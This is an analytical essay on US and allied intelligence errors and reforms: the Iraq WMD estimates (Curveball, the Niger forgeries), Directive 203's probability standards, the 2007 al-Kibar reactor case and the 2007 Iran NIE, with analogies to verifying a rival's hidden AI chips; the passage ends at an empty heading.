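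CIA officers argued about Curveball at a meeting on 19 December 2002. The officer responsible for relations with Germany said that nobody had properly checked him and that his reports had improved suspiciously over time. A weapons analyst replied that they were detailed and technically accurate, and her view prevailed. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that the Germans had been unable to verify his claims. Nine days later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claims to the UN Security Council.

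The division chief says he warned CIA Director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, before the speech. Both deny it. The commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, perhaps in a weaker form, but found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them. Those nine days were the last good chance to stop the claim, but Defense HUMINT should have stopped it in 2000 by refusing to circulate the reports of a man it had not checked.

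After the invasion, the CIA identified two captured trailers as probable biological plants, and Curveball recognised parts of them in photographs. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Investigators also learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, and that he was outside Iraq in 1998 when he claimed to have been present at a fatal accident in one of the plants. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why a wall blocked the path he said the trailers used to enter and leave the site.

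### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell Iraq up to 500 tonnes of yellowcake (uranium refined from ore). Vice-President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said Iraqis had met him in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Both believers and sceptics could therefore cite Wilson's trip in support of their view.

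Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected once a year, so buying more in secret would have mattered mainly as a sign of intent. The agencies mentioned Niger in the body of the estimate but left it out of the key judgments, and INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that purported to document a sale of uranium to Iraq. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, soon told the other agencies that it doubted them. The CIA officers who received the papers kept no copies, and the agency's weapons analysts did not ask for them until months later. Meanwhile the analysts kept answering senior officials' questions without mentioning the doubts. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam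 had recently sought uranium from Africa. The CIA had reviewed the speech, and nobody in the agencies had asked him to remove the line.

IAEA officials recognised the forgery as soon as they read the papers. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and the papers contained misspelled words and wrong official titles. The CIA could have stopped the claim in October by checking that date against a calendar. It withdrew the reports in April 2003, after the invasion.

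Besides these papers, the British claim relied on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service who led a British review in 2004, considered the claim well founded for that reason. Jafar, the physicist who had run Iraq's secret enrichment programme, told the survey group that Iraq had made only two contacts with Niger after 1998 and that neither concerned uranium.

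### How doubts turned into certainty

All three claims fitted what analysts already believed. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered the enrichment programme that Iraq had secretly expanded after Israel bombed Osirak, and realised that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought. In 2002 analysts worried that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

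Fear of missing another weapons programme is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make a programme more likely to exist. In the simple rule for when to attack, that fear belongs in L, the loss from ignoring a real programme, which political leaders have to weigh. The analysts let it raise p, their estimate of the probability that the programme existed. Leaders who had their own fears after the attacks of 11 September 2001 then probably counted the same danger twice, once in p and again in L.

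Analysts also treated missing evidence as proof of concealment. Inspectors had searched for mobile plants for years without success, and the CIA told a senior policymaker that the fruitless searches "indicate they are well hidden". If Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them, its denial was not evidence either way. The WMD Commission concluded that some analysts had built a theory about the tubes that no fact could disprove.

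The chemical estimate relied mainly on satellite photographs of tanker trucks of a type Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002, analysts saw more of these trucks at ammunition depots. They inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that so many trips meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq had therefore resumed production within the past year. If the analysts were 80% sure of each inference, given the one before, they should have been only about 51% sure of the last. In the estimate, the agencies stated as fact that Iraq had resumed production.

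Iraq may not have been moving more trucks. The United States had begun photographing suspected weapons sites much more often in March 2002, the same month the trucks seemed to multiply. Before then, satellites had not regularly photographed the barracks at Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, so nobody knew what a normal month there looked like. After the war, imagery analysts decided that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply. An agency that starts watching a rival's data centres more closely should likewise expect to see more happening at them.

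Curveball's 100 reports made the case that Iraq had a biological weapons programme look much stronger than it was, though more reports from one untested source add almost nothing to the first. Articles in the president's daily intelligence brief had the same effect on readers when they covered one subject day after day, all from one source. Some chemical weapons analysts had doubts about large stockpiles, but Curveball's stories of a hidden biological programme persuaded them that Iraq was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

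The agencies also dropped caveats when they presented the intelligence to the public. In its chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the Senate committee found the classified estimate and the unclassified paper very similar. But in the classified version the agencies wrote "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", and admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of those efforts. In the public version they stated their judgment as fact, writing "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts". The public could not compare the two until the White House released extracts of the estimate in July 2003. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* highlights the words the public had not seen.

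In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. According to RFE/RL (2004), Butler found that the dossier left out intelligence officials' warnings about how limited their information was. He also thought it should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. Britain's foreign intelligence service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the Iraqi programmes, so most of its reports were inferences.

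Sir John Chilcot, a member of Butler's committee, led a much longer inquiry that reported in 2016. He concluded that the government had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify, and that neither intelligence officials nor policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. In twelve years, American analysts did not write one paper on whether Saddam might have disarmed.

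### Why Saddam stayed ambiguous

In 1991 Saddam at first tried to hide part of his arsenal. The inspectors were more intrusive than he expected, and that July he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Few people knew about the destruction, and Iraq kept too few records to prove it afterwards.

Saddam needed to convince inspectors that he had disarmed so that the UN would lift the sanctions ruining Iraq's economy, but he also wanted Iran to believe that he was still dangerous. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, he thought weapons of mass destruction had saved him twice, first against Iran in the 1980s and then in 1991 by helping to keep American troops out of Baghdad.

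Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors even when they had nothing to hide, because a thorough inspection would have exposed the country's weakness. After Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq had to release documents it had concealed. Its declarations became more accurate, but inspectors found its promises harder to believe because they now knew how much it had kept from them.

Saddam misled his own side as well. He did not tell his senior officers until December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and some still thought in March 2003 that he was keeping chemical weapons in reserve. An American spy among those officers could have reported in good faith that Iraq had them.

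Much of this explanation comes from prisoners. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group when it completed its report, warned that "one should not look for much of an audit trail", according to The Washington Times (2004). The only incentive interrogators offered Saddam was a chance to shape his legacy, and he may have preferred to be seen as a clever bluffer rather than a ruler whom sanctions had forced to disarm. The evidence that the weapons did not exist is stronger than the evidence about his reasons, because it does not depend on anyone's memory.

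### What the inspectors found

Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1441 that Iraq readmit them and fully declare its programmes. The CIA and other agencies thought Iraq had agreed to inspections partly because it was confident it could hide its weapons.

The inspectors returned at the end of November. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. Blix's inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads. They also found missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit, and Iraq began destroying these under their supervision in March. In February Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. Large quantities of old material remained unaccounted for, but he warned the council not to assume this material existed.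 The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger papers were forgeries, and it found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. On 7 March Blix said he needed months to finish, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

The inspectors' findings had little effect because governments had not asked the inspectors to prove that weapons existed. At a U.S. Senate hearing after the invasion, a speaker defended the war by quoting the resolution's statement that Iraq had not made a full disclosure. On this reading, Iraq had to prove its innocence, and a clean inspection did not do that. Powell told the Security Council that inspectors "are not detectives". But Iraq had no weapons to hand over and no adequate records of destroying its earlier ones, so it could not have fully met the demand even if it had stopped obstructing.

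The American position had some basis, because inspectors had missed much of Iraq's biological programme before 1995 and a few months of visits could not cover the whole country. This justified caution about the searches that found nothing, but not about the tubes or the Niger papers, where inspectors had found positive evidence that two American claims were wrong. The CIA accepted that the Niger papers were forged but still held that the tubes were for centrifuges. By then American and British troops were already in place around Iraq.

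### Pressure, or choosing what to hear

The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the estimates, though critics of the war have long argued that the Bush administration got the intelligence it wanted. The analysts the commission questioned all denied changing a judgment because of such pressure. The suspicion that Iraq had hidden weapons also predated the administration. Analysts had held it throughout the 1990s, and foreign services outside Washington's control shared it. Powell and his staff spent days before his speech removing doubtful material, which suggests they wanted the case to be accurate as well as persuasive.

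But the commission's members wrote that they "were not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the weapons expert Cirincione (2005) accused them of treating political leaders as passive victims of bad analysis. He noted that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball. He also wrote that nobody could yet say whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

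The two removals are evidence of pressure from managers inside the CIA, but do not show that it came from the White House. The commission's report contains better evidence that politics could affect analysts without anyone giving an order. An Energy Department analyst at the meetings on the estimate denied any pressure, then conceded that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not restarting its programme. The intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea that Saddam had disarmed, even as an exercise.

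In Britain the argument was mainly about presentation. Butler found that in March 2002, when the government began to consider military action, the intelligence was "insufficiently robust" to show that Iraq was breaking UN resolutions (Cordon, 2004). Six months later Blair called the dossier "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (PBS, 2004). Butler found no deliberate distortion, and Blair told Parliament that "no one lied, no one made up intelligence" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) argues that the body of Butler's report is more damaging to Blair than its conclusions.

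The two sides are probably right about different stages. Analysts made the false claims and attached high confidence to them. Politicians and their staff decided which claims to publicise and often left out the doubts, even when they had access to them. INR's objection was at the end of the key judgments, where officials could have read it. The reforms that followed dealt mainly with how analysts work, but better analysis does not help if leaders ignore its caveats.

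### What would show that a rival has no hidden chips?

A government that suspected a rival of hiding AI chips could make most of these mistakes again. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50% chance that China has hidden a large stock of chips for a secret training run, and China lets inspectors into its known data centres. If the inspectors find nothing, the analysts should lower their estimate only to the extent that the inspectors would have found the chips if they existed.

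Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that China has hidden chips, and that any hidden chips are all at one of 200 known sites. If inspectors check 20 sites chosen at random and find nothing, the probability falls only to about 47%. If they check 160, it falls to about 17%. But if the analysts think any hidden chips have a 40% chance of being somewhere not on the list, even a clean search of all 200 sites leaves the probability at about 29%, and further visits to those sites cannot lower it. Analysts who raise the 40% after each clean visit can never be reassured, which is roughly what happened with Curveball's trailers.

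Records can reduce false alarms but not eliminate them. The agencies based their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile partly on material that Iraq could not account for. Any count of chips will also have gaps, because chips fail and owners resell or smuggle them. A company that scraps 5,000 old chips without a witness may be unable to prove it later, just as Iraq could not prove what it had destroyed in 1991. Serial numbers and an outside observer's report, both recorded at disposal, would be much better evidence than a denial after an accusation.

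Analysts looking for chips have one advantage over those who looked for nerve agent, because chips must draw power to train a model, while nerve agent can sit in a bunker without using any. At the rate estimated for the Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, 100,000 high-end chips would draw about 160 megawatts. If analysts could match every large electrical load in a region to a known use, that would be real evidence that no project of that size was running there. It would not rule out a project spread over ordinary commercial sites, where inspectors would have to examine how the chips were working.

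A state suspected of hiding chips may refuse inspection even if it is hiding nothing. It might want rivals to overestimate its computing power, as Saddam wanted Iran to overestimate his weapons. If rivals are threatening to sabotage its AI projects, it might also fear that they would use a complete list of its data centres to choose targets. Analysts should therefore expect many innocent states to refuse, and treat a refusal as weak evidence of hidden chips.

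## Analytic reforms after Iraq and the Syrian reactor of 2007

After the Iraq estimate, Congress and the intelligence agencies changed the rules for writing intelligence so that analysts would show readers where a judgment came from, how sure they were of it and who disagreed. In April 2007, about two months before the agencies adopted the main set of rules, Israel brought Washington evidence of a secret reactor in Syria and asked President Bush to bomb it.

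### What analysts now have to do

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, a job the CIA's director had previously done. During the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, George Tenet was therefore responsible for the agencies' joint view while also running the CIA, the agency most committed to the mistaken view. The act also required the new director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and "independent of political considerations", as quoted in ODNI's *Objectivity*. Congress also wanted reviewers to check whether analysts explained their uncertainty. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

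ODNI turned these demands into Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued on 21 June 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards for analysts' work, several of which address particular errors over Iraq.

Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including whether a source had access to what he reported, what might motivate him and whether the other side could be deceiving them. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements*, also requires a numbered note wherever a judgment or a confidence level depends on a source. ODNI encourages analysts to sum up the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole. An honest summary would have disclosed that the claim about Iraq's mobile biological plants came almost entirely from Curveball. It could not have shown that he was lying, but Colin Powell would have benefited from knowing how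 much the claim depended on him.

Analysts must also keep probability, or how likely a claim is to be true, apart from their confidence in the evidence behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance, but with low confidence. The 2015 directive gives each probability term a fixed range:

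| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

Analysts are not allowed to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. If analysts were only about 51% sure that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, as in the tanker truck example, the probability scale would have required them to write "roughly even chance" instead of stating it as fact.

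The directive also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions. When an important judgment depends on an assumption, they must say so, explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and name signs that would change their judgment. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations. American analysts had not assessed the possibility that Saddam had disarmed.

Analysts must now explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The CIA's public paper on Iraq had not named the Energy Department among those who doubted its view of Iraq's aluminum tubes. An analyst who fears being treated like Curveball's critics can also now take a complaint about bias or political interference outside the agency, to an ombudsman at ODNI.

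### The building at al-Kibar

American analysts had suspected for years that North Korea was helping Syria with nuclear work. In a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials dated the contacts to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably nuclear, and in 2005 they heard of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Satellite images showed a large building near the Euphrates, at a site they called al-Kibar. The building had none of the visible signs of a reactor, such as a cooling system, large ventilation system or heavy power supply, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof that hid its outline.

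In March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), they copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed North Korean workers inside the Syrian building and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon that had supplied plutonium for North Korea's first nuclear test. When Israeli officials showed them to the Americans in April, Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure."

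CIA analysts matched windows, doors and holes in the walls in the stolen photographs with satellite images. The government's imagery agency and Energy Department nuclear experts also examined the photographs. The CIA then used two "red teams", people whose job is to test a conclusion from outside. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, officials gave one outside specialist the images without telling him where the building was, and within days he identified it as a North Korean reactor. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, ordered a group of senior analysts to prove that it was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, but the best alternative they found was that Syria had built a fake reactor.

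This was a much better test than the CIA had given the tubes. But both red teams worked from the same stolen photographs, so their agreement was weak evidence that the photographs were genuine. The match with the satellite images was stronger evidence. Secrecy also limited how many people could object. Hayden recalled that an agency becomes more certain by consulting more people, but that he had to keep this group small.

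### What "low confidence" meant

On 17 June 2007 Hayden told Bush and his advisers that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. The agencies had found no reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, no means of making the fuel, and no work on a warhead.

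Hayden did believe that Syria wanted a bomb. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), he says he told Bush that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme and that the CIA could think of no other use for it. An official at the 2008 briefing also distinguished belief from evidence when reporters asked how the agencies could believe something with low confidence. The label described how much evidence they had, which fell well short of proving the conclusion.

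None of the four judgments, as participants reported them, included a probability, and a president who hears only "low confidence" may well take it to mean "probably not". Using the scale that ODNI later adopted, Hayden could have said that al-Kibar was very likely part of a weapons programme, and explained in a separate sentence that his confidence was low because the agencies had found only the reactor.

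The difference affects the decision rule because p, the probability of a real danger, can be high even when confidence is low. Confidence matters more for deciding whether to wait, since new evidence is more likely to change a judgment based on little evidence. By August, officials thought the reactor at al-Kibar could start within weeks or months, so waiting was risky.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone. A rough calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose analysts put the chance of a weapons programme at 95% before they looked for the plant, and would have missed a real one 70% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 93%. Even if they would have missed it only 20% of the time, the probability is still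 about 79%. A high chance of missing the plant is reasonable, because the agencies had looked at the larger reactor building from above for two years without recognising it. Syria also might not have built a plant yet, since a reactor that has never run produces no used fuel.

The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden later told others he had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden denies this. If Woodward is right, Hayden stated the evidence accurately but broke the principle that analysts must not shape their work to suit a policy.

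### Bush's refusal and Israel's raid

In his memoir, Bush recalled telling the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless his own intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Trade Arabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* contrasts this with his decision to invade Iraq. Makovsky concludes that Bush felt he lacked the political cover to strike once Hayden had used the words "low confidence".

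Bush had other reasons to refuse. He wrote that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*. His secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, feared a war with Syria and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said half in jest that every administration gets one pre-emptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already had its own. CIA officials thought covert sabotage was unlikely to work. Few senior advisers wanted an American strike, and Woodward's sources described Vice-President Dick Cheney as the "lone voice" for one in June. Bush might therefore have refused even if Hayden had said "medium confidence", though the low-confidence assessment gave him a simple reason to offer Olmert.

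On 12 July Bush chose to send Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Olmert feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. He answered the objection that nobody had found a weapons team by saying it might be hidden inside a secretive Syrian research centre, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*. The CIA had similarly argued that Iraq's mobile plants were "well hidden". Olmert's argument was stronger because analysts had checked the reactor, whereas the CIA never had a mobile plant to show.

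Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tonnes of explosives on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. The attack was preventive, since Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. Israel said nothing, because psychologists who had profiled Assad advised that he might not retaliate if he could deny the attack. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off the planes, and did not strike back. Few governments criticised the raid, whereas many had criticised Israel's strike on Osirak. However, the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* notes that Israel and the United States released almost nothing about the al-Kibar raid for seven months.

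Hayden later told Ynet that his analysts had been wrong to expect Assad to go to war. In the decision rule, this was an error about the losses from attacking, unrelated to the dispute over confidence labels. It is hard to say how wrong they were, because they had been judging an American attack, which Bush told Olmert he would have to explain to Congress. Assad would have found such an attack much harder to ignore than a raid that Israel did not acknowledge.

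### What the inspectors concluded

The IAEA learned of the allegations only in 2008. By then Syria had demolished the ruins, removed equipment and buried the rest. Inspectors visited the site in June 2008, and Syria refused to let them return. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

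The agency's evidence included the building's dimensions, which were close to Yongbyon's, and pumps large enough to cool a reactor of that size. Syria claimed that the pumps served a water treatment plant, but it had connected them to the plant only after the bombing. The inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed them to the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. The agency could not assess three other sites allegedly linked to the reactor. It regretted that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

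Some members of the agency's board objected that "very likely" was too weak for a finding that Syria had broken its obligations, according to a 2011 Carnegie Endowment analysis. The agency had addressed this objection in a footnote, explaining that absolute proof is impossible and that inspectors must draw reasonable inferences. Despite the objections, the board reported Syria to the Security Council.

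Stronger evidence came after Assad's fall. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the agency about another secret site, where inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in finished fuel rods, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026). Inspectors returned to al-Kibar that August, and the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports. But he avoided calling the programme clearly military, according to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026).

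Analysts in 2007 were troubled that they could not find fuel for al-Kibar. If Syria made the rods for that reactor, as seems likely, the fuel existed and they failed to detect it. The rods do not show that Syria had a reprocessing plant or a warhead design.

### Good practice or too much caution?

Former officials draw different lessons about the new approach from the episode. According to Woodward, the CIA specialists who had worked on al-Kibar were pleased to have avoided the overreach of the Iraq case. An official at the 2008 briefing, who Lewis believes was the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, called the separate confidence levels "lessons learned".

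Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who all took part in the Bush administration's deliberations, argue in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011) that foolproof evidence usually arrives too late, citing Saddam's nuclear progress before 1991. They write that for years Cheney asked about North Korean nuclear officials visiting Syria, and analysts replied that they had low confidence in any nuclear cooperation. Only Israeli photographs of the reactor changed the analysts' minds. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) blames the administration's own exaggerations over Iraq for the agencies' unwillingness to support another major operation based mainly on intelligence.

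The Al-Kibar case shows that the agencies could reach a correct judgment and admit what they did not know. It does not show that the reforms prevented another error like the one over Iraq's weapons, because the reactor existed and a strike on it would not have been based on a false alarm.

The critics are right that the United States might have missed the reactor without Israel's help. Once Syria had finished the pump house in August 2007, satellite images would have shown no further construction before the reactor started up. But a more confident label in 2005 would not have fixed this, since analysts then had only a plain building and some suspicious visitors, the sort of evidence on which they had made false claims about Iraq. The critics' case is stronger for June 2007, when the agencies believed Syria had a weapons programme but used a label that made them sound doubtful. The 2015 directive,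 under which analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", partly addresses this.

### Are the judgments more accurate?

The first version of ODNI's Directive 203 is dated four days after Hayden's briefing, so al-Kibar was a single test of habits that analysts had already adopted. The directive also requires each agency to review its reports regularly against the nine standards. These reviews can show whether analysts described their sources and considered alternatives. Accuracy is one of the nine standards, but reviewers who read a forecast soon after publication cannot yet know whether it is right.

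A proper test would collect judgments that use the probability terms and check how they turned out. If the terms mean what the directive specifies, between 80% and 95% of claims that analysts call "very likely" should prove true. To learn whether the reforms helped, researchers would also need judgments from before 2007, when the terms had no fixed percentages.

Testing whether analysts' stated probabilities are accurate takes many judgments. Suppose analysts label 20 claims "very likely" and are perfectly calibrated, so that each claim has an 87.5% chance of being true. They would still be wrong about five or more of them roughly one time in ten, by chance. Some of the most important judgments can never be checked, because a government acts on them. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar before it ran, so nobody can now find out whether Syria would have used its plutonium for a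 bomb.

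## The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran

In June 2007, Thomas Fingar received a nearly finished National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. He chaired the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint estimates for all the US intelligence agencies. The draft repeated the agencies' view since 2005 that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, but the final version, approved in November, said that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. The agencies had mistaken a halted programme for an active one for years. They found the error before any government attacked because of it, and the White House published the correction.

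### What the agencies judged

On 3 December 2007 the administration released three pages of key judgments from a classified document of about 140 pages. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), as the released text is titled, the agencies gave these confidence levels:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iranian military bodies were developing nuclear weapons on government orders until autumn 2003 | High |
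| Iran halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| It did so mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran is at least keeping open the option of developing weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran will probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some time in 2010–2015 | Moderate |
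| Iran could eventually build nuclear weapons if it decided to | High |

The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme, because of gaps in the intelligence. All the agencies said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. They also could not judge confidently whether it would maintain the halt or had already set a date or condition for restarting.

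The agencies were therefore most confident about an event four years in the past. A government deciding whether to attack would have cared more about what Iran was doing at the time, but the agencies' judgment about that extended only to mid-2007, and they held it with moderate confidence.

Some of the estimate's wording would break a rule that U.S. intelligence agencies later adopted against putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. The agencies had "low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material, which leaves a reader unsure whether to worry. But they had learned something from Iraq, and this time they stated that they did not assume Iran wanted nuclear weapons.

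### The work that continued

In a footnote to the first sentence of the key judgments, about the halt, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as the design and construction of a weapon, plus any covert work on uranium conversion and enrichment. They excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors and described as civil. Iran had resumed that enrichment in January 2006 and installed many more centrifuges at its Natanz plant in 2007.

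The declared work mattered as much as the halted work because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Enriching uranium to the level that most power reactors use takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Enrichment is also usually slower than designing the weapon, which Treverton (2013) calls a well-understood engineering chore in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the CIA.

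A country needs both enough fissile material, such as enriched uranium, and a finished weapon design to have a bomb, so stopping work on whichever takes less time may not delay the bomb. If Iran needed until 2012 to enrich enough uranium and two years to complete a design, it could leave the design untouched until 2010 and still have a bomb in 2012. The agencies' forecast changed little. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to have a weapon before the early to mid-2010s, and in 2007 they thought it would probably have enough uranium between 2010 and 2015.

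In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop its declared enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not. American policy was directed mainly at that enrichment, so the halt to the weapons program did not remove the reason for the sanctions. The halt did suggest that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits and might respond to pressure.

Intelligence agencies reporting on a rival's AI project could cause the same confusion. If they announced that a rival had stopped trying to automate AI research, newspapers might report that the race was over, even if the rival was still building the data centres it would need to resume.

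### How the agencies changed their minds

In May 2005 the agencies assessed "with high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, though they did not think its position was immovable. Late in 2006 Fingar's council decided to update that assessment. Members of Congress who feared that the administration was preparing for war with Iran also wrote a requirement for a new estimate into the 2007 defence authorisation law.

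New intelligence began to arrive in the first half of 2007, but the agencies had not yet evaluated it when Fingar received the June draft. According to the journalist Gareth Porter, the new intelligence included communications among people suspected of working on weapons. A press report that the blog Pundita (2007) reposted describes notes of Iranian officers' deliberations. Fingar postponed the estimate, which annoyed members of Congress who were waiting for it, and his staff reassessed the old evidence along with the new.

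Analysts had to consider whether Iran had planted the intelligence. Iran wanted to avoid further sanctions, so it had a motive to fake evidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme. The CIA and other agencies organised a red team to test that possibility. Fingar told Greg Bruno of the Council on Foreign Relations that three teams had checked for deception and all had rejected it, and that the intelligence did not come from a single source or document. Analysts also wrote an annex on other possible explanations, and senior officials had to defend the conclusion in the White House situation room.

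A hypothetical example shows why these checks were important. Suppose analysts initially saw a 20% chance that Iran had halted its programme, and expected to receive such reports 60% of the time if the halt was real and 15% of the time if it was not. The reports would then raise the probability to 50%. If the deception tests justified cutting the 15% to 2%, the probability would be about 88%. The three checks were not fully independent, because the teams examined the same material, but they were much more rigorous than any the agencies had applied to Curveball's reports.

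In 2005, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, they wrote that Iran was less determined than they had been judging, so by their own later account they had been too sure for two years.

### The decision to publish

The agency heads met on 27 November to approve the estimate, and first decided not to release any of it. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had set a policy in October of keeping key judgments classified. The agency heads thought they were writing for senior officials who already knew that enrichment determined how soon Iran could build a weapon. They put the halt first because it was the largest change, and this order also fit the new analytic standards.

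Bush heard the conclusions on 28 November and decided that weekend to publish them. He wrote in his memoir that the finding was so stunning he expected it to leak. Vice-President Cheney agreed, saying "Everything leaks." Fingar also gives a more principled reason, that the United States had used its earlier intelligence to persuade other countries to pressure Iran and so owed them the news that its judgment had changed. In *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, an essay written twelve years later, he finds this argument hard to dispute.

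The agency heads should have been less surprised, since Congress had already asked for an unclassified summary, as long as it protected intelligence sources, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. If the agencies had planned for one, they could have explained the enrichment problem at the start. By December it was too late, because Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, feared that if he rewrote the text, Congress would compare the two versions and accuse the administration of manipulation, as critics had done over the public paper on Iraq.

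### Did it stop a war?

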